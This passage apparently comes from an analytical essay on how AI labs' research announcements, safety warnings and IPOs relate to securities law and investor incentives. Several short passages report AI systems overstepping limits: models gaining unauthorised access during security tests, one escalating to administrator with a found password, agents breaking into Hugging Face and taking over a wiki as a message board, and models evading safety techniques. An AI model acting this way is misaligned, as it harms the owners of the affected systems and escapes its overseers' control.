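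Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident when a lab gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. This is because such a lab warns only if it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards, which Ding says include publicity, remove this guarantee. In Ding's numerical example, warnings raise the risk of an accident once the rival accelerates after more than three-quarters of them.

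Ding's model doesn't include investors. The simplest way to add them is to count any gain in the share price as part of b. If investors like warnings because they suggest a powerful AI model, labs will warn more often and rivals will accelerate more often. If investors fear lawsuits or regulation, b falls and labs hide more. Both cases are inferences from the model.

The model also leaves out customers and assumes that labs can't exaggerate a hazard or publish other evidence of progress, although Anthropic's warning came with benchmark results. It includes only one rival, which makes only one decision, and it assumes the lead is small enough for the rival to catch up. If the lead were larger, news of progress would discourage the rival, giving an advanced lab a reason unrelated to investors to advertise its lead.

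### How publicity could pay for further results

Each of these models describes one decision, but the effects could build up over time:

1. A lab publicises a striking result.
2. Investors raise their estimate of what the lab is worth.
3. The lab raises more money for the same number of shares.
4. It spends the money on computing.
5. The computing helps it produce more striking results.

Suppose publicity raises Tarn's share price from $50 to $55 just before it sells 10 million shares. Tarn receives $550 million instead of $500 million, and the extra $50 million buys computing. If results from that computing later raise the price by another 3%, the second effect is 0.3 times the first. If every further round is also 0.3 times the one before, the total effect is:

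10% × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …) = 10% / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14%

With a ratio of 0.5, the total would be 20%. The loop would keep growing by itself only if the ratio were 1 or more, which seems unlikely to last because investors get used to impressive results and each improvement tends to need more computing power than the last.

Anthropic's share sale in November will help it pay for its compute commitments, so the link from selling shares to buying compute is relatively easy to see. The link from publicity to the share price is the least certain. The loop is slow because a new data centre takes years to build, so a lab may have to sell shares again before it has new results to show.

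A loop like this can work without anyone exaggerating. If the results are real and investors value them correctly, the loop sensibly directs money to the labs that can use it best. But it can make an exaggerated claim partly true, because money raised on the claim can pay for the work that later supports it. That makes it hard to decide afterwards whether the original claim was honest.

The same loop can also work against Tarn. If its share price falls, selling the same number of shares pays for less computing, so Tarn has fewer results to show before its next share sale.

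### Predictions for a boom and a downturn

Based on these models, labs might respond to changes in the market by publicising more research, talking more about revenue, or becoming more secretive. All three predictions are inferences, since none of the models covers an AI lab that is raising money from investors. The predictions also conflict, because each model emphasises a different benefit or drawback.

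| Response | Why it might happen in a boom | Why it might happen in a downturn | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More display of research | Investors pay much more for a leading lab than for an ordinary one | Labs still have bills to pay and must work harder to persuade investors | Labs that need outside money announce more research before they sell shares, and less afterwards |
| Shift from research to revenue claims | Less likely while investors are paying for distant profits | Investors want evidence of sales and cash | After share prices fall, revenue makes up more of what labs announce, whether or not they are about to sell shares |
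| More secrecy | Rivals have the money to copy anything useful, and labs with plenty of cash have less to prove | Research news no longer raises the price, but it still helps rivals | Papers contain less about methods and appear later, while outside tests show that models are still improving |

Bhattacharya and Ritter's model gives the clearest reason to expect a company under financial pressure to reveal more, because its need for money determines how much it will reveal. *Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory* draws on Verrecchia's and Dye's work to make a similar prediction, that companies more sensitive to outsiders' perceptions will disclose more. Stein's model better supports the shift towards revenue, if investors give more weight to current earnings in a downturn. The case for secrecy comes mainly from Verrecchia and Ding.

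A count of announcements can't show why labs announce more or less. Labs may announce more in a boom because they have more computing power and therefore more results. In a downturn, they may announce less because they are hiding their work or because it is going badly. Outside tests of released models would help distinguish between those two reasons, but they can't measure models that a lab keeps to itself.

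Comparing labs would be more informative, because they differ in how soon they need investors' money. Anthropic has just raised enough to pay its bills for the next year or two, OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and Google DeepMind gets its money from Alphabet. If the need for investors' money drives publicity, OpenAI's research announcements should increase before its listing by more than the other two labs' do. If labs are responding to what investors currently like, announcements from all three should change at about the same time. But three labs are a small sample, and a major new model at any of them could produce the same pattern.

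The best evidence would be a record of what each lab finished and when, including unpublished work. Ding proposes requiring labs to log every safety evaluation confidentially with an oversight body or outside evaluator, which could compare the log with the public warnings. A similar log of research results could show whether labs hold back good results until just before a share sale, and whether they publish disappointing ones at all.

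## Selling shares: the rules on publicity and how earlier companies behaved

A lab gains most from a higher share price just before it sells shares, which is also when US law most restricts its publicity. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public before it files a prospectus with the SEC. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview or advertisement that never mentions shares can count as one if it raises investors' interest in the company. Lawyers call this conditioning the market. The rule is meant to make investors rely on the prospectus, because they can sue over mistakes in it.

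### What a company may say, and when

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. A confidential draft does not count as a filing, so Anthropic could not promote its shares during the nearly five months in between, even though its plan to sell them was public.

It could announce the plan under Rule 135. The rule (eCFR, *Notice of proposed registered offerings*) limits such a notice to basic facts such as the company's name, the type and amount of shares, the expected timing, and a brief account of how and why the company is selling. The notice can't name the banks running the sale. Anthropic's notice (2026) was seven sentences long, gave no revenue figures and didn't mention Claude.

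Companies may also sound out investors privately. The SEC proposed allowing this before an IPO filing in *Solicitations of Interest Prior to an Initial Public Offering* (1995), but it did not open the option to all companies until 2019, and then only for talks with large institutions.

| Period | Anthropic's dates in 2026 | Main limits on publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until 26 October | No offers to the public, apart from private talks with large institutions |
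| From filing to pricing | 26 October to 18 November | The company may make spoken offers and hold a roadshow; written offers must mostly take the form of the prospectus |
| After pricing | Until about 13 December | The company may sell, but dealers must still make the prospectus available to buyers, so new claims could make it out of date |

A roadshow is a series of presentations to possible buyers. A company that filed confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before the roadshow starts, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so Anthropic could not have begun its roadshow before 10 November.

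A company that breaks these rules may have to give buyers their money back, and the SEC can delay the sale. In practice, the consequences are often mild. In August 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders as the company prepared to go public. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus, which made it liable for any false statements in it, and held its IPO the following week. The software company Salesforce postponed its IPO that year by only a few weeks after the *New York Times* profiled its chief executive.

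### Where a research paper fits

None of the rules mentions research papers, but two exemptions probably cover most of them.

The first exemption, Rule 163A, covers material a company publishes more than 30 days before its public filing, if the material does not mention the share sale and the company takes reasonable steps to stop spreading it during those 30 days. In early June, just after the Rule 135 notice, Anthropic published an essay predicting that AI would soon improve itself, as Fortune (2026) reported. The essay appeared more than four months before the public filing, so the exemption probably applied if the essay didn't mention the sale.

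The other exemption, Rule 169, has no time limit. It allows a company to keep releasing factual information about its business during an IPO if:

- it has regularly released the same kind of information before
- the timing, manner and form are much the same as before
- it intends the information for people such as customers and suppliers, and not for investors
- the information contains no forecasts and doesn't mention the share sale

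Suppose the invented lab Tarn has posted a mathematics paper on its website every month for two years. It can very likely post another in the month of its IPO. If Tarn instead holds its first press conference about a theorem, or its bankers send the paper to fund managers, the exemption probably no longer applies. The publicity could still be legal, but Tarn would have to argue that it wasn't an offer.

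Forecasts are riskier to publish than results because Rule 169 doesn't cover them. A paper showing that a model proved a theorem is factual, but a prediction that the next model will replace most programmers is a forecast. Rule 168, a similar exemption for listed companies, does cover forecasts, so Anthropic will have more freedom before its next share sale than it had before its first. That freedom may grow under a May 2026 SEC proposal, which *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, by Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues, describes as extending enhanced registration and communication benefits to many more companies. In *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework*, Davis Polk expected that the final rules could come before the end of the year and affect share sales in 2027.

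Neither exemption depends on why a lab published a paper or on what it left unpublished. A lab can therefore follow the rules and still release its most flattering results before a share sale.

### Liability for the prospectus

A company has to be much more careful in its prospectus than in a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, whereas an investor who sues over a blog post normally has to prove that the company lied or was reckless. Directors and banks can defend themselves against a section 11 claim by showing that they checked the facts carefully, but the company can't use that defence.

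Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83. If investors discovered an important false statement in the prospectus and the shares fell to $63, claims could reach $22.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could attribute to other causes. The SEC's review does not protect against such claims, because the SEC does not vouch for a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

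Forecasts get less legal protection in an IPO than at other times. A 1995 law shields a listed company from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided it gave meaningful warnings alongside them. Congress excluded IPOs from this protection, but courts apply a similar principle, that an optimistic forecast may not be misleading if specific warnings accompany it. A company going public therefore has a strong reason to include such warnings with its forecasts.

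### False claims, half-truths and praise

Outside the prospectus, much depends on what kind of exaggeration a company makes. Suppose Tarn tests a model on 200 problems and the model solves 9.

| Kind of statement | What Tarn announces | AI-related case |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Our model solved 30 problems" | Delphia and Global Predictions, 2024 |
| Misleading omission | "Our model solved 9 of 10 problems", without adding that staff picked the ten afterwards | Presto Automation, 2025 |
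| Harmless praise | "Our most exciting model yet" | None |

Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers that made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. They settled with the SEC for $400,000 in total, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company supplied the speech recognition in the first units Presto installed. Presto had also falsely claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still needed human help. Presto settled without paying a penalty.

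A company faces less legal risk if it says nothing at all. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. If Tarn announces that its model solved nine hard problems and doesn't mention the other 191, an investor would have a weak case. Claiming "nine of 10" would be much riskier because it implies a success rate.

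Dario Amodei told investors in Anthropic's roadshow video that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if the company does this right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Such praise is too vague for anyone to prove false in court, so there is no enforcement case for this kind of statement.

Prosecutors have taken on more serious frauds. In August 2026, a federal jury convicted Brent Kovar, who had taken about $24 million from at least 400 investors in a Ponzi scheme that Kovar sold as AI-powered, as described by Faridi (2026), in *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud*. Other cases have begun with allegations that prosecutors or the SEC still had to prove:

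- In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024), the Justice Department announced charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin, who founded an education company. The alleged lies were mostly about its revenue and customers, not its AI.
- In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.
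- The SEC sued two companies over a trading platform whose AI signals allegedly never existed. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, puts the sum taken at $12.5 million.

None of these defendants resembles a leading AI lab. They sold AI that did little, did something other than what they claimed, or didn't exist, whereas a lab under pressure from investors is more likely to exaggerate a real result.

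The SEC has since begun looking at AI companies' disclosures more generally. Its head of enforcement, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that inaccurate statements could lead to action, though EconoTimes notes that Reuters identified no company under examination. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are looking for scams that use AI to fool people on social media, and for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. None of this coverage describes a lab overpublicising a correct theorem.

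### Companies that said more before selling shares

Some earlier companies appear to have used the freedom that the law left them. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, compared 41 publicly traded companies that sold new shares with similar companies that didn't. From about six months before the sale, the sellers sharply increased how much they disclosed. The increase was largest in the kinds of disclosure where managers have the most choice, and tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling too.

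One innocent explanation is that companies tend to sell shares when business is going well and they have more to talk about. Lang and Lundholm therefore allowed for each company's current and future earnings, and the increase remained. But good news can take many years to affect a company's earnings, as research often does. New investors also need information, so a company that tells them more may be treating them fairly.

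The later price movements are harder to explain innocently. Some of the 41 companies had disclosed at a steady rate, while others had greatly increased their disclosure. Both groups' shares rose before the sale, relative to the comparison companies. When the sale was announced, prices fell slightly in the steady group, but in the other group they fell much further and kept falling. Lang and Lundholm suggest that the extra disclosure had "hyped" the shares, and that investors corrected only part of the mistake before they bought. Each group was small, though, so a few bad performers could account for much of the difference.

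Forecasts did not become more common before the sales. Securities law discourages forecasts at such times, so managers seem to have increased legally safe kinds of publicity. For an AI lab, research results would be legally safe publicity.

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) found that companies could raise their share price with no new information. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, they studied 95 companies that changed to an internet-style name, usually ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. The cumulative abnormal return averaged 74% over the ten days around the announcement and did not reverse in the following months.

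The gain was similar whether or not the company had much to do with the internet, so most of it probably came from the new name itself rather than from news that the business was changing. As with EntreMed, many of the companies were small enough for a few eager buyers to move the price. The sample ended before the crash, so the finding that the gain "did not reverse" applies only to the boom.

Several of the same researchers then studied companies that dropped their internet names after the crash (Cooper, Khorana and others, 2005). These companies' shares gained about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. Managers had presumably noticed that investors' tastes had changed. Both studies apply better to small companies that add "AI" to their descriptions than to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose investors already know what they do.

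### SpaceX's market and Anthropic's warnings

Two very large AI share sales in 2026 show what companies put in a prospectus besides their accounts. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI, published its prospectus in May and went public in June. It estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, of which AI makes up $26.5 trillion, or 93%, mostly from software for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Rockets, satellite internet and mobile service account for the other $2 trillion or so.

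Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* that the full estimate is around 1,500 times SpaceX's yearly revenue. A figure that large can influence even sceptical investors, because someone who thinks SpaceX will win just 1% of the AI market is still imagining $265 billion a year, about 14 times its revenue. But it would be hard to sue over the estimate, because SpaceX did not predict that it would earn the money, and it explained how it had added up the components. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion in a prospectus is not a false statement just because it turns out wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides important facts about its basis.

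Risk factors, the section on what could go wrong, fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

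Anthropic also reported harm that had already occurred. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company had a legal reason to describe such incidents, because US courts have let investors sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened.

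Anthropic promoted itself in the same document. In a letter to investors, the founders described the company as "a deeply values-driven organization" that exists largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

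Some statements promote and warn at once. Anthropic listed among its risks that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Investors can read this as a warning that a misaligned model could sabotage that work, or as a sign that Claude is good enough to do it. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo reported. Eight days later, it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Meeting it is also very good news for Anthropic, because the company's plan depends on AI improving AI.

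Commentators disagree about how frank the warnings were. Mills calls them the wildest in IPO history. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice to sound like a normal company. They are using different standards, since the warnings are extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Amodei's own public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

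Like Anthropic's caution about future growth, these warnings are weak evidence of what its managers privately believe, because omitting one could cost the company billions in court. Leaving out catastrophic risk would have been especially dangerous for Anthropic, since its leaders had talked about it in public for years. Specific admissions are more informative to investors than general ones. For example, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result," although a vaguer sentence would probably have satisfied the lawyers.

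The warnings evidently did not scare many buyers away, since Anthropic's IPO beat the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some buyers may even have taken the warnings as a sign of how powerful the models were, though we can't tell from the price how many did.

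## Announcements by AI labs in 2025 and 2026

AI labs announce research throughout the year, whereas a company publishes a prospectus when it sells shares. Five episodes between October 2025 and December 2026 show how a lab's research, its rivals and its need for money can interact. The useful facts about each are what the lab announced, whether the claim held up, how close in time the announcement was to a fundraising, and what else could explain the date.

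### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that others are still working on. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In mid-October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

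GPT-5 had searched the mathematical literature and found papers that already contained the answers; it hadn't solved any of the ten itself. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Finding those papers was useful, since even the person keeping the list had missed them. Days earlier, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck had described a similar find accurately, saying that the problem had been solved 20 years before. As the news spread, people left out that earlier solutions existed.

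OpenAI's staff had sold shares at a $500 billion valuation about two weeks earlier, so the post came too late to affect that sale. Haste and enthusiasm also seem a more likely explanation than a deliberate lie, because anyone could check the claim by opening the papers. Incentives can still contribute to honest mistakes, since people tend to check good news about their own company less carefully than bad news.

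Later claims about Erdős problems were better supported. In January 2026 OpenAI and another AI company, Harmonic, said their systems had solved one of the problems, though some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot. Later, but still within a year of OpenAI's false claim, an internal model at the company found what Smithsonian Magazine calls a clever solution to a problem Erdős posed in 1946.

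### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

The warning mostly held up. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. Microsoft also reported substantial improvements over earlier models on its own security benchmark, according to Brave New Coin. Microsoft had interests on both sides, as a partner in Project Glasswing and a major investor in OpenAI.

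Mythos Preview then helped to find a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering for protection against future quantum computers. Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an improved attack in June and published it in July. The designers confirmed that the attack roughly halved the block size an attacker needs, a measure of how hard the main calculation is, and they withdrew HAWK on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026). They had good reason to defend HAWK, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was real.

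Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in an interview. OpenAI was doing something similar. Ding notes that it had offered some security users special access to its models since February and expanded that programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement.

The benchmark scores that Anthropic published alongside its warning resembled advertising, because they mainly showed how good the model was. Anthropic privately gave software makers the details they needed about flaws in their own products. The public scores still had some use for defenders, because many organisations outside Project Glasswing had to decide whether to update their software urgently and needed evidence that the danger was unusual.

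The case for warning defenders depends on how much time it gives them to fix flaws. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in six months. If Anthropic sells Mythos to everyone at once, defenders get no head start. If defenders get it two months early, they can fix many of the worst flaws before anyone uses the model against them. Delaying the release without announcing it would have achieved part of this, but only a public warning reaches organisations Anthropic doesn't know about.

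Anthropic also gave up some sales until June, when it released a similar model for general use. Giving up sales makes the warning more believable, although computing capacity was scarce and Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model anyway.

Anthropic raised money at a $965 billion valuation in May and sent regulators its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, so evidence of a lead in April was very well timed for the company. But Anthropic did not fully control when the news came out, because Mythos first became known through a leak from an unsecured data store, as Brave New Coin also reported.

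OpenAI faced a similar suspicion in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the incident to show off its models' hacking skills. Fortune (2026) found no evidence of this and cited reports that OpenAI's own safety teams were alarmed. Yet OpenAI still used the incident to seek customers, ending its blog post about the break-in by inviting companies to apply for access to its models for cyber defence.

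### Calls for a slowdown before two IPOs

In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that the most advanced AI was developing too quickly for regulators to keep up, and called for a global slowdown. In the same two weeks, they released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free use of their tools and filed confidential drafts of their prospectuses, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Anthropic's warning came in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about self-improving AI published just after the company announced its plan to sell shares.

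According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Quartz (2026), advisers told Altman that OpenAI could wait until 2027 to go public at $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower valuation, and he refused to go below $1 trillion. By mid-September OpenAI had dropped its plan to list in 2026. Anthropic was still aiming to list before Thanksgiving, Wheatley (2026) reported on 1 October in *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*.

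Nobody can check a call for a slowdown the way mathematicians check a proof. Anthropic's November statement that AI was dramatically speeding up its progress gives some support to one part of the warning, but the statement relied partly on forecasts and came from the same company that issued the warning.

On 14 September, Michael Burry, the investor who accused technology companies of inflating their profits, attacked the calls for a slowdown as self-serving and a form of self-promotion, according to Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026). In his view, companies that seek trillion-dollar valuations while talking about an apocalypse are in effect talking up their own price. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026) adds that the warnings could serve the labs' competitive interests. For example,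 OpenAI might be able to afford strict safety rules that would ruin a small newcomer.

Burry also has financial interests. *L'investisseur Michael Burry affirme qu'il serait bénéfique pour l'humanité qu'un krach boursier* reports that he has bet against companies in the AI boom, that he said a stock-market crash would be welcome if it kept OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, and that he called a crash a lesser evil than building an AI that turns on humanity. If he was serious, he objects more to who is giving the warning than to the warning itself.

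### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

The accusation can mean that the labs' leaders don't believe their own warnings, or that they believe them and profit anyway. Two warnings, neither made just before an IPO, are fairly good evidence that the leaders believe them. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls. In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

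Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added, according to *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026). Coxon also accused both labs of acting irresponsibly, so loyalty to a former employer is unlikely to explain the remark.

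Even early warnings could still have been partly self-interested. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI safely, and fear of what others might build helped it attract donors and scientists. A sincere warning can also advertise how capable a lab's next model is.

Another reply to Burry is that warnings invite lawsuits and regulation, which a marketing department would normally avoid. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In November, Claims Journal reported that nonprofits had sued to block further development of the most advanced models, quoting the leaders' own warnings against them. Lawfare described how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic in June to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost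 three weeks. It isn't clear how much Anthropic's warnings contributed to that decision, but a government that believes a model is dangerous has a reason to restrict it.

These costs count against the idea that the warnings are *only* marketing, but less against Burry's point about competition, since a company may accept regulation that burdens its rivals more. The subscribers similarly allege in their lawsuit that the calls for a slowdown are a way to restrict competition.

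A real slowdown would also hurt investors. Anthropic's IPO price depends on years of fast revenue growth, which would be much harder to achieve without better models. So either the labs' leaders cared about something besides the share price, or they didn't expect anyone to grant their request. Calling for a global slowdown requires little of a lab when nobody has agreed to one, and both labs went on releasing models. A lab might sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is better evidence of sincerity because the company gave up sales without waiting for its rivals.

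One could test the marketing theory by comparing the dangers that labs publicise. If warnings were marketing, labs should advertise dangers that make a model look impressive, such as an ability to hack anything, and keep quiet about those that are mostly embarrassing, such as a model escaping its supervisors. The record is mixed. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. But Forlini recounts that OpenAI also confirmed to reporters that it had known about its agents turning a German wiki into their own message board and had not reported it.

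### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid can't, so the equations would no longer describe one at that point. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer.

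On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. In the proof, a smooth force applied to a fluid at rest creates a shrinking vortex that spins faster and faster. This settles the Millennium Prize problem under its official terms, which allow such a force, but the proof doesn't cover fluids with no external force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in some detail:

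1. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on several other questions, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove the same statement.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They found a breakdown there.
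3. OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to others.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

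The Lean check succeeded, so the result is correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the original problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was "thrilled" by the solution but called two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the heroes of the story. They had spent years developing a method of building a breakdown from infinitely many layers, each smooth by itself. The layers' combined force was not smooth enough for the prize, and the AI systems overcame that last obstacle.

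Rivalry explains the date of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement much better than a share sale does, because OpenAI was private and expected to list its shares in 2027. Altman said that OpenAI started work because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, adding, "We were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumours named Navier–Stokes, according to Kahn's *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (2026). Anthropic had not solved it, but the rumours led OpenAI to a proof.

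OpenAI was open about wanting publicity. It declined to claim the prize and said its goal was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models." It put the cost of the attempt at millions of dollars. If that means $5 million, a 0.0006% rise in OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would have covered it, so a lab would hardly need an approaching share sale to make such an attempt worthwhile.

OpenAI also chose which problem to publicise. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, of which about 130 billion went on Navier–Stokes and the rest on Euler and other problems. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both numbers, since they show that it made many attempts. But someone who read only the headline might think OpenAI had picked one famous problem and solved it in four days.

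### The dispute over credit and conduct

The rumours began with two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic. Working together and using models from several companies, including OpenAI, they had proved that solutions to the Euler equations with a smooth force can break down.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean-checked proof for Euler |
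| 28 August | OpenAI begins training its new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumours and starts its search |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | After the Lean check, OpenAI contacts the two mathematicians |
| 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster publishes the pair's results and an account of the talks with OpenAI |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

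Both sides published in a hurry. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on a readable version, but released their work early after OpenAI heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of their papers "can only be described as AI slop." The rush had made the paper's explanation worse but did not affect its mathematics, which had passed the Lean check.

According to Buckmaster, Bubeck said twice during the talks that he wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat.

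Bubeck gave a different account, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said he had suggested that Buckmaster become lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He denied ever trying to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he said he had immediately withdrawn, and complained that Alpöge had refused to join the meetings. Altman said everyone at OpenAI had acted with integrity and had offered to let the pair publish first.

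Both accounts include the remark about Buckmaster's career, and in both Bubeck considered Alpöge's employer a problem. They differ on which paper the authorship request concerned and what the remark meant. Nobody has independently examined the private calls and messages.

In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input." According to OpenAI's published account, staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and combined the agents' ideas. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both accounts can be true, but "very little human input" describes only the mathematics and leaves out the work of the people who managed 10,000 agents.

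Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of Codex helped improve its models. It points out that its Euler proof covers a different case, without an external force. Its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But the method came from published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity is weak evidence that OpenAI's model learned it from private drafts. The Next Web suggests that the terms of the pair's accounts and the agents' logs could help establish whether OpenAI's systems used the pair's work.

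Investors want to know what OpenAI's model can do, and the proof would be stronger evidence of that if the model found the approach unaided than if it learned from two experts' drafts. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it.

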